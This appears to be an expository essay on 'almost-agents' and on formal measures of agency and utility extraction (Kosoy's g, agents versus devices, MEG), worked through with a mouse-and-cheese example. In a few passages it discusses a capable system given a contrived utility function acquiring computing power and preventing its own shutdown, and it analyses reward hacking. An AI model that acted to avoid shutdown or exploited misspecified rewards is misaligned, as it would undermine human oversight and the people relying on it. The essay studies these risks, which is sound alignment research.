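# Almost-agents without a coherent utility function, and how measures of agency treat them

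## What an almost-agent is, and why it tests attempts to read goals from behaviour

An almost-agent is a system that behaves as if it had goals, although no simple, fixed goal accounts for what it does. One example is a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that drives straight until it bumps into something, turns through a random angle and drives on, until its battery runs low. After an hour most of the floor is clean, and its owner will naturally say that it was trying to clean the floor. But it will drive around for just as long in a spotless room, and it will pass within an inch of a heap of dust without turning towards it. The goal of cleaning the floor therefore explains only some of its behaviour, and it isn't obvious which goal, if any, one should assign to it.

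Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed procedures that would automatically write down a system's goal. An agency measure scores how well the system's behaviour can be explained as pursuing some goal. Utility extraction infers which goal it is, and both methods are hard to apply to almost-agents.

A policy is the rule that determines what a system does, given what it has observed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history so far (all the system's past actions and observations) to a probability for each possible next action. The vacuum cleaner's policy can be written in one line. A policy also covers histories that never happen, such as one where the vacuum cleaner spends an afternoon on the deck of a ship in a storm, so anyone who watches a system sees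 only a sample of its policy.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or each whole history. A system with that utility function acts to make the expected number large, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from numerical feedback, mostly talk about reward functions. A reward function gives a number at each step, and the total serves as the utility.

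### Which preferences a utility function can represent

Some patterns of preference fit no utility function. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which ones do. They considered choices between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
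- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third thing C is better than a gamble at the same odds between B and C.

A chooser satisfies all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succ M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

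where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under $L$. Preferences that one utility function can represent in this way are coherent.

The numbers come from the continuity axiom. Suppose a householder prefers a spotless floor to a half-clean one, and a half-clean floor to a muddy one. We assign 1 to the spotless floor and 0 to the muddy floor. If the householder is indifferent between a certain half-clean floor and a gamble with a 70% chance of spotless and a 30% chance of muddy, the half-clean floor gets 0.7. The independence axiom then lets us average such numbers in more complicated lotteries. Because the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, the theorem determines $u$ only up to its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

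This is a theorem about representation. It does not imply that the chooser computes any numbers. It allows any outcome to have a high number, so a preference for muddy floors can be coherent. It also leaves open what counts as an outcome, which matters a great deal.

### Goals as a way of predicting

We can't test a vacuum cleaner's preferences by offering it lotteries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a different account, based on prediction, of when it makes sense to attribute goals to a system. From the physical stance, we predict a system by applying the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that each part does the job for which an engineer, or evolution, shaped it. From the intentional stance, we assume that the system has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. The intentional stance is the only practical one against a strong chess program,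 because an opponent can't work through the code by hand but can predict that the program will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if we can predict a system well from the intentional stance, it has beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside it, and there is no further fact to find.

The intentional stance works only partly for the vacuum cleaner. "It is cleaning the floor" correctly predicts the state of the carpet at five o'clock but wrongly predicts what the machine does in a spotless room. "Drive, bump, turn" predicts both correctly and is no harder to remember. So the stance can work to a greater or lesser degree, and its usefulness also depends on what other descriptions the observer has available. It is more useful to the owner than to the engineer who wrote the program. A measure of agency has to assign a number to how well the stance works, which Dennett left to judgement.

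### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the best-known argument that we can't replace judgement about a system's goal with a search for a utility function it maximises. He was answering the claim that a very intelligent AI would avoid incoherent choices that others could exploit, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah agreed that it would look like a maximiser but denied that this shows it has goals, because everything looks like a maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 essay by Katja Grace, notes that others had made this observation before him. Grace disputes his conclusion but not the observation.

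The proof takes one line. For any deterministic policy, let the utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$ be

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy collects the full mark at every step, and a system that departs from it collects less.

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Such a robot could have a random number generator wired to a motor that, once a second, jerks the arm left, jerks it right or leaves it still. Nothing in the robot represents an aim. In a minute it can produce any of $3^{60}$ (about $4\times10^{28}$) sequences of movements. After watching it, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to all the others, and by that function the robot has achieved the best result possible. This works even if a wire snaps at second 40, because the function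 can assign 1 to the sequence that includes the snap. A contrived utility function like this rewards exactly the observed behaviour and nothing else, so one can be written for any system.

The step-by-step version can fail when actions affect how long a system keeps running. Suppose a robot's policy is always to twitch, and its battery dies after ten steps, but it could have run for 100 steps by spending step three plugging itself in. At one point per twitch, plugging in would score 99 and the actual policy only 10, so the actual policy would no longer be the best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for any other. The actual policy then scores 0, and no other policy can score more, however long it runs.

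No utility function makes choosing at random strictly better than the best single action, because an average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them. A utility function can fit the twitching robot's record exactly, as above. For the robot's random policy, the best available fit assigns equal utility to all three movements, and then a robot that never moved would score just as well.

None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern, because the outcomes here are whole histories. Transitivity only constrains a chooser who meets the same options again, and a history never recurs. An apple on Tuesday, after refusing a banana on Monday, is a different outcome from an apple on Monday. If outcomes have to be states of the world at a single moment, the axioms constrain behaviour again. But such states leave out things that people care about, such as how a situation came about.

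Leike and colleagues had used a closely related construction for the opposite purpose, because they wanted reassurance that reward functions are expressive enough for AI alignment. They argued that as long as some acceptable behaviour exists, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all behave acceptably. This helps a designer who has to choose a reward function, but the same expressiveness makes it harder for an observer to infer one from behaviour.

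### What a restriction on utilities has to do

The twitching robot, the vacuum cleaner, the chess program and a bottle cap therefore all have a utility function. Having one distinguishes between them only if we restrict which utility functions count.

The contrived function just copies the data. Specifying which of the $3^{60}$ sequences occurred takes about 95 bits, and the function contains all 95 but doesn't help predict second 61. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his logic but builds a definition from this objection, proposing that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser. Suppose two programs predict a robot that twitches every second. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other simulates the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the one that the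 contrived function scores highest. The second program is far longer and predicts nothing more. For a chess program, modelling it as a maximiser can be the better way to predict its moves.

This definition is close to Dennett's, but "best" can mean either the model that takes a particular observer the least effort to use or the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. Shah objected that the definition is too broad to support an argument that agents are dangerous, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, and laptops are no reason to fear a takeover. The objection is stronger against the first reading, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer, except for a constant set by the choice of programming language. That constant matters little for long and intricate behaviour, but the vacuum cleaner's whole policy is a few lines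 of code, so a constant of a few hundred bits could by itself determine whether it counts as an agent.

A usable restriction must require both that the utility function is simple and that the system does better by it than most other policies would. Simplicity alone is not enough, because the simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, and every policy maximises it. The formal measures differ mainly in how they combine these two requirements.

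Even sensible restrictions can leave several candidates. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies how to infer reward machines, small automata that track what has happened so far and assign reward accordingly. It calls the problem ill-posed because different machines can make the same policy optimal. Even knowing the entire policy would not settle which machine is right, so more observation would not help. The paper singles out the machine with the fewest nodes as minimal, which is reasonable but only a convention.

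A more radical response is to stop describing goals as utility functions. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes describing an agent's goal as something like a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it does not yet provide a procedure that one could apply to a vacuum cleaner.

### The 2022 proposal

The idea of using almost-agents as test cases comes from a 2022 project proposal by a team in SERI MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research. The team had a month for the project and posted its plan online for criticism. It wanted to test a definition of agency by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy. Her definition is part of PreDCA, a scheme in which an AI would find the agents in its model of the world, identify its user among them, infer the user's utility function and act on it. The team nicknamed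 the scheme's two central procedures the "Agentometer", which scores agency, and the "Utiliscope", which extracts the utility function.

The team planned, among other things, to construct edge cases, "weird almost-agents" that "don't really have a utility function", and see what results the procedures gave for them. In a good answer, the world that maximizes the extracted utility should be one that the system wants. Kosoy encouraged the project but thought its scope was far too large for a month. She was fairly confident in her definition of agency, but said the extraction formula was only her best guess after thinking about it for a short time.

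The criterion is right to examine the utility function's peak, because that is where a powerful optimiser will go. A function can closely match a system's everyday behaviour and still peak somewhere dreadful. But the criterion assumes that there is a world the system wants, which is in doubt for an almost-agent. Nobody knows, for example, what world a bump-and-turn vacuum cleaner wants. A procedure applied to such a system can reject it as a non-agent, fit a utility function with some error, fit one that misleads, or fail to decide between several. Rejection is clearly right for the twitching robot. The harder cases are systems that do seem to want something, but not consistently.

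### Acting on the answer

Errors in the extracted utility function matter because the MATS group's design would use it to choose an AI's actions. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (August 2022) proposes an AI that learns to predict the world, extracts its human operator's utility function from what it has learned, and then searches for the sequences of actions that score highest under that function.

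Such a design can fail before extraction begins, by picking the wrong agent. The group worried that its Agentometer would find many things with higher scores and simpler goals than a human being, such as chess bots, evolution and thermometers. The design can also pick the right agent but misread its goals. The group wrote that if people don't resemble maximisers closely enough, the result would be "a simple utility function with maxima that the operator wouldn't endorse". It guessed that people do come close enough, but called this an empirical question.

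Giving a capable system a contrived utility function is no safer than giving it an ordinary one. The twitching robot satisfies its own function by doing nothing in particular, but another, capable system given the same function, written as one exact description of how the world must be, would have to act to make the world match it. The reply to Shah points out that such a system would have reason to acquire computing power and to make sure that nobody switched it off.

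Small errors in an extracted reward function can reverse its ranking of two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. An extracted function that values each room at 1 has the right sign everywhere and looks like a fair approximation. Yet it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, and prove that this is nearly unavoidable over the set of all policies, including random ones. The only exceptions are two functions that rank every policy identically, and pairs in which one function is constant. They conclude that learned reward functions may serve better as aids in training a policy than as targets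 to optimise. They also concede that their definition is strict, because a single pair of policies makes two functions hackable even if no actual search would ever move from one policy to the other.

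## Three formal measures of agency and the utility functions they return

A simple example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how formal measures of agency work and where they disagree. A mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

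A mouse that never chooses at random has four possible policies: go to the cheese, avoid the cheese, always go left, or always go right. Going to the cheese has an expected utility of 1, avoiding it has −1, and always going left or always going right averages 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Intuitively, the mouse that always goes to the cheese wants it, the 80% mouse wants it but is clumsy, and the mouse that always goes left has no interest in it.

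### Kosoy's g: how rare is a policy this good?

Kosoy's measure draws a policy at random and asks how likely it is to do at least as well as the system. The blog post *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk she gave on her scheme, writes the score as

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ \ge\ U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\,\big].$$

Here $G$ is the program under study and $G^*$ is the policy it actually carries out. $\lceil G\rceil$ is the program's boundary, the outline across which its inputs and outputs pass. $U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)$ is the expected utility if some other policy $\pi$ were running inside that boundary. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the baseline policies, a probability distribution over the alternatives. (The post's explanation in words has "worse" where the formula has "at least as good". The formula is right.)

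Suppose the baseline gives each of the four mouse policies a probability of 1/4. Only the perfect mouse's own policy does as well as the perfect mouse, so its $g$ is $-\log_2(1/4)=2$ bits. Three of the four policies do at least as well as always going left, so the mouse that always goes left has a $g$ of $-\log_2(3/4)$, about 0.42 bits. All four do at least as well as avoiding the cheese, so the mouse that avoids it has a $g$ of 0. Each additional bit halves the share of baseline policies that do at least as well, so a $g$ of 20 means that about one in a million does.

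To extract a utility function, Kosoy's scheme sets this score against the function's description length $K(U)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$P(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}[\,U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\,]}\;=\;2^{-K(U)+g(G\mid U)}.$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with $2^{-K(U)}$ as a prior that favours simple goals and $2^{g}$ in place of the likelihood. Suppose, to see why a likelihood might take that form, that evolution or a programmer picks a policy at random from the baseline policies that meet some standard on $U$. If one baseline policy in four meets it, each of those becomes four times as likely as before, a factor of $2^g$ with $g=2$. The argument is only heuristic, because it sets the standard at whatever level the observed system happened to reach.

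The MATS group's *Finding Goals in the World Model* justifies the rule more directly, by assuming that the probability of the evidence grows exponentially with the operator's $g$. The group thought that in a realistic version this probability should fall again above some value of $g$, since people are intelligent but not perfect. It also doubted that one bit of simplicity should count exactly as much as one bit of $g$, and proposed to find the right weighting by testing the rule on simpler agents.

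The difference $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$ also measures how much of an agent the program is. A system counts as an agent when its success by some standard is more surprising, in bits, than the standard's description is long. Our mouse can't pass this test because its $g$ never exceeds 2 bits, and "+1 for cheese" takes more than that to write in any ordinary programming language. Its $g$ could be higher if it faced more situations. If it could meet the cheese in 100 distinguishable settings, with two possible moves in each, there would be $2^{100}$ policies, only one of them perfect, and a perfect mouse would have a $g$ of 100 bits.

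Before this definition Kosoy had proposed another, "goal-directed intelligence", which compares lengths instead of counting rivals. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a set of beliefs about the environment $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

$$K(\pi')\ \ge\ K(U)+D(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)+g.$$

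The term $D(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)$ measures in bits how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior $\zeta_0$ that favours simple environments. It stops anyone from explaining a policy by inventing beliefs to suit it, such as the belief that every other action leads to disaster. In words, the shortest program that performs as well as the policy must be at least $g$ bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together. Kosoy's first version counted the amount of computation as well as program length.

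Kosoy (2023), in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, revised the idea into a single score for a policy:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\,E_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big).$$

$M$ is a universal computer, and $\zeta_M$ is the simplicity prior it defines, which serves as the agent's beliefs. The formula searches over all goals and all such beliefs for the pair that best accounts for the policy. The overview also lists a variant that replaces the minimum with the probability used in the mouse example. If the baseline gives each policy a weight of about $2^{-K(\pi)}$, the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ contributes $2^{-K}$ to the probability by itself, so the variant can't exceed the original measure by more than a constant. Kosoy left open whether it can be much lower.

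### Agents and devices: which description predicts better?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well two kinds of description predict a system's outputs, rather than measuring how well the system performs. A device description gives the input-output rule directly, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn". An agent description gives a goal, and a planner works out the actions.

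Write $x$ for the inputs so far and $y$ for the outputs. The probability of the outputs, if the system is a device, is an average over all candidate devices $d$, each with a prior weight $w_d$. If the system is an agent, it is an average over all candidate goals $u$:

$$M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule yields

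$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)}{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)+M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy $\pi_u$ needs some allowance for mistakes, because otherwise a single slip would rule out every goal. Orseau and colleagues use "epsilon-greedy" agents, which take one of the best actions for their goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. Nobody tells the test what $\epsilon$ is, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1. With two possible actions, exactly one of them best, and $T$ decisions of which $T^+$ were best, the average is

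$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

The test needs a track record, so the mouse runs ten times, with the cheese on each side five times. The agent description has a single goal, "get the cheese". If the mouse makes the best choice all ten times, this goal gives its record a probability of 1/11. The device description has one unknown tendency for when the cheese is on the left and another for when it is on the right. The same averaging gives 1/6 for each side, and 1/36 for the whole record. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, or about 77%.

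The agent description is more probable because it has one unknown number, while the device description has two. The agent description says that it goes for the cheese with some rate of error, and that one rate applies to both sides. The gap widens with more data, and after 100 flawless runs the agent description has a probability of about 96%. The gap widens faster in a world with more situations, since a device description needs a new entry for each situation and a goal may not.

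The agent mixture can also include sequences of goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ that the system switches goals at step $t$. For a system that never switches, including these sequences lowers the predictive score by at most $\log(t+1)$, which is small. A system that pursues one thing and then another can therefore count as an agent even though no single fixed goal of the kind on the list explains its behavior.

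### MEG: how much does a goal help in predicting a choice?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also follows Dennett in measuring prediction, but it compares goal-directed explanations against pure chance. MacDermott and colleagues start from a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. In the mouse example, the position of the cheese $S$ influences the move $D$, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, $T$. The analyst chooses which variable to treat as the decision and which as the target that the utility depends on.

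The next step is to say what behaviour a utility function predicts. An agent could pursue the same goal with any degree of skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that is attainable. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision these policies all have the form

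$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches perfection, and a negative $\beta$ describes a system that does badly on purpose. MEG is the improvement over chance that the best of these policies achieves in predicting the actual decisions:

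$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ E_\pi\Big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac1k\Big],$$

with $k$ the number of available moves. Where there are several decisions, their terms add up, and the expected utility in the exponent takes account of later choices.

For the 80% mouse, the best-fitting policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires $\beta=\log 2$. That policy gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19. A perfect mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. These figures use natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit.

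Because $\beta$ is fitted, the score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling all the utilities would improve the perfect mouse's predictive score from −0.13 to −0.018, although the goal would be the same. MEG is zero for any utility that the decisions can't affect, and for a policy that picks its moves uniformly at random.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG can be used to extract one. The analyst names a target variable $T$, and the score is the highest MEG that any utility function over $T$ achieves. Gradient ascent adjusts the utility function and $\beta$ together to match the model's behaviour to the system's as closely as possible. If a neural network represents the utility function, the search may stop at a local optimum, so in practice it gives a lower bound on the score. The search also requires running various policies in the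 system's environment, which an observer with only a recording can't do.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions influence a final variable only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on the intermediate variable as on the final one. If the mouse wants cheese only to avoid hunger, and its moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, then it scores at least as high for pursuing cheese as for avoiding hunger. This makes agency easier to detect, because nobody has to trace consequences far into the future. But the method can also return a means instead of the end it serves, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the extracted goal.

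### The three scores side by side

The agent/device column again uses a record of ten runs, with the cheese on each side five times. The 80% mouse gets the cheese in four of the five runs on each side. "Get the cheese" is the only goal on the list.

| Mouse | Kosoy's $g$ (bits) | Probability of being an agent | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 2 | 77% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 2 | 65% | 0.19 |
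| Always goes left | 0.42 | 1% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 77% | 0.69 |

The clumsy mouse, which goes to the cheese 80% of the time, has the same $g$ as the perfect one. Its expected utility is 0.6, and among the four deterministic policies only the perfect one reaches 0.6. If the baseline instead includes random policies, with the chance of going to the cheese on each side drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then 8% of policies do at least as well as the clumsy mouse, so its $g$ is 3.6 bits. The perfect mouse's $g$ becomes infinite, because the probability of drawing a perfect policy is zero. A value of $g$ therefore means little unless the baseline is also given.

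MEG also gives the mouse that avoids cheese the maximum score for pursuing it, because a goal predicts behavior equally well whether the system seeks it or flees it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that one can multiply the score by −1 for any policy that does worse than random. The agent/device test behaves the same way because it averages over error rates up to 100%, and a mouse that gets every choice "wrong" is very predictable. This is defensible when measuring agency, since consistently avoiding cheese is no accident. But it could be disastrous when extracting a utility function, because an AI that ignored the sign of $\beta$ would give the mouse the cheese it was avoiding. A simple fix is to allow only positive $\beta$ and error rates below chance.

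### How each measure keeps out contrived utilities

Since a contrived utility function fits any system, each measure needs a reason to reject it.

In Kosoy's scheme, the reason is the length of the contrived function's description. Suppose a system faces $n$ situations with $N$ possible actions in each, and a uniform baseline makes all $N^n$ policies equally likely. Only one policy satisfies the contrived function perfectly, so that policy has a $g$ of $n\log_2N$ bits, the highest possible. If the actions follow no pattern, listing them also takes about $n\log_2N$ bits, so the two quantities cancel, apart from a constant for the surrounding program.

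Specifying an extra action in a utility function raises $g$ by no more than it lengthens the function's description, at best. Requiring one particular action out of $N$ divides the share of successful rivals by $N$, which adds $\log_2N$ bits to $g$, but naming that action takes about $\log_2N$ bits of description. If the function also has to specify the situation in which the requirement applies, the added description is longer than the gain in $g$. Commenters on the scheme have argued that specifying more actions must tip this balance, because each one eliminates more rivals and so raises $g$, but the longer description offsets that gain.

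A uniform baseline fails when a short rule generates many actions. Take the utility function "act exactly like this brain". Its length is roughly that of a description of the brain, however many situations the brain might face, while its $g$ grows with every situation. Suppose the description takes $10^{15}$ bits and each situation allows 1,024 possible actions, so that each action takes 10 bits to specify. After $10^{14}$ situations, the actions take more bits than the description of the brain, and the contrived function has a positive score.

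The contrived function must also beat the person's real goal. If that goal accounts for 6 of the 10 bits in each situation, the contrived function gains 4 bits on it per situation and overtakes it after about $2.5\times10^{14}$ situations. A policy can easily cover that many, because it includes histories that never happen. Fifty yes-or-no observations in a row allow $2^{50}$ histories, or about $10^{15}$. An AI that relied on this rule would conclude that the person's goal was to behave exactly as they do, including their mistakes.

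Weighting the baseline by simplicity removes the advantage. If each policy has a weight of about $2^{-K(\pi)}$, the brain's own policy has a weight of at least about $2^{-10^{15}}$. The contrived function's $g$ therefore can't exceed $10^{15}$ bits by more than a constant, however many situations there are. The function also can't be much shorter than the brain's policy, because anyone who has the function can recover the policy by looking up which action it rewards in each situation. The score is therefore about zero. Kosoy's 2023 overview makes the same point about the version that compares lengths.

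Partly contrived functions are harder to exclude. *Finding Goals in the World Model* argues that a person's irrationality will show up as a lower $g$ rather than as odd exceptions in the utility function. The arithmetic above supports this for scattered mistakes, because the added complexity of each exception lowers $g$ at least as much as the better fit raises it. The claim is doubtful for regular mistakes. If a 30-bit clause accounts for a thousand otherwise surprising actions, adding it raises $g$ overall, and the habit becomes part of the extracted goal.

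Simplicity weighting also limits how well a genuine goal can score, because an optimiser can be a very short program that states the goal, tries all the plans and picks the best. A commenter on Kosoy's overview showed this for approximations to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly for a given goal but needs unlimited computing power. Such an approximation has a length of about $K(U)+c+K(n)$, where $c$ covers the planning method and $n$ sets how thoroughly it searches. An enormous $n$ can have a tiny description, so a powerful optimiser may score little more than the constant $c$ on its own goal. The baseline policies would also include this short program, which would match almost any agent's performance. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards the version without limits on computing time as a toy model. A realistic measure would penalise computing time as well as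 length, so a program that tries every plan would be heavily penalised.

The same constant affects the agent/device test. A finite list of goals excludes contrived ones because nobody puts them on it. Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting all computable devices and goals by $2^{-\text{length}}$. But any agent can then be described as a device by adding a fixed-length program that interprets goals, and the contrived construction can describe any deterministic device as an agent, also with a fixed added length. No amount of evidence could then push the odds beyond certain limits in either direction. Penalizing devices for computing time restores the difference, but everything may then start to look like an agent because agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time spent planning. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, which gives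 goals a weight of $2^{-2\,\text{length}}$. This is a sensible fix, but the factor of two isn't derived from any theory.

MEG has no penalty for complexity. It excludes contrived utility functions by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. If the actions are the target, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. Leaving the actions out works only if the targets don't reveal them indirectly. Suppose the targets include where the mouse ends up as well as where the cheese was. A utility function over those two facts can reward any combination of them, and all four deterministic mice now score 0.69, including the one that always goes left. Most actions in a realistic environment leave traces, so an analyst who includes everything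 in the targets lets contrived functions back in, but one who includes too little may miss the goal.

### Is any of this objective?

Each measure depends on choices its user makes, such as a baseline, a programming language, a list of goals or a set of target variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

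Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are strange but do little damage to MEG. In one, a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese. They object that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. But MEG is zero in this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't prove the mouse has no such goal. That is true, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none. Zero is still a fair score, because the mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence either way.

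Their black hole example is stronger. Whichever way the mouse moves, it ends in the black hole. If "in the black hole" is a single outcome, the mouse has no influence and scores zero. If the analyst treats falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also depend on what counts as an outcome.

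The most serious conceptual problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise is granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not take cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Two goals that differ by one condition predict the same behaviour wherever that condition doesn't vary, so more runs in the same grid won't distinguish them. A simplicity prior will favour the goal with the shorter description, but which description is shorter depends on the language they're written in rather than on anything about the mouse.

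They also doubt that the method extends to several agents. If two mice choose at the same time and each responds to the other's choice, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the calculation no longer breaks up into separate steps. Game theory offers ways to handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This practical objection applies to most settings where people would want to use these measures on an AI.

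Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that different weights can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because the networks were linear. A linear network's behaviour can be worked out by multiplying its layers together, so the weights did contain the information that the classifier failed to find.

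Proponents of these measures can reply to the main objection that they never claimed objectivity in that sense. *Agents and Devices* is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", and in it Orseau and colleagues call whether something is an agent "observer-relative", because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of description. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept the measures as heuristics, provided that people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

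A measure that is relative to a chosen baseline and set of variables is mostly adequate for monitoring, because an engineer can hold both fixed and watch the score to see whether a system has become harder to explain without goals. It is less adequate for a design like Kosoy's, in which an AI acts on the extracted utility function, because the designer's choices then help determine what the AI does to the world. Those choices can do harm even if we call them relative. Kosoy expects the extracted utility function to depend less on them as a system becomes more strongly agentic, and she grants that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. Kosoy conjectures instead that a perfectly agentic policy largely determines its own utility function, though she concedes that the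 conjecture is false as first worded.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent. The agent must maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to those environments. An almost-agent fails the optimality condition by definition. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, still treated precise and measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something to work towards.

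### Four outcomes of extraction

When someone applies one of these procedures to an almost-agent, the result will be one of four kinds.

- Rejection: no utility function earns its keep. In Kosoy's scheme, $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$ is not clearly above zero for any $U$. In the agent/device test, the probability of a device is close to 1. With MEG, no utility function over the chosen targets predicts much better than chance.
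- Fit with error: one utility function clearly scores best, the system departs from it now and then, and the worlds that the function ranks highest are ones the system does favour. The departures appear as a lower $g$, an $\epsilon$ above zero or a finite $\beta$.
- Misleading fit: one utility function clearly scores best, but the worlds that it ranks highest are not ones the system favours.
- Undetermined: several utility functions score about equally well and disagree about which worlds are best.

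If the 80% mouse wants cheese, the extracted utility function fits its behavior with some error. When cheese is the target, MEG rejects the mouse that always goes left. If the grid only ever contains one piece of cheese, the extraction can't determine whether a mouse wants cheese in general or that particular piece. The outcome depends on both the procedure and the system, so the same mouse can get a different one if the analyst changes the targets. For example, when the target is where the mouse ends up, the mouse that always goes left gets a perfect score for wanting to be on the left.

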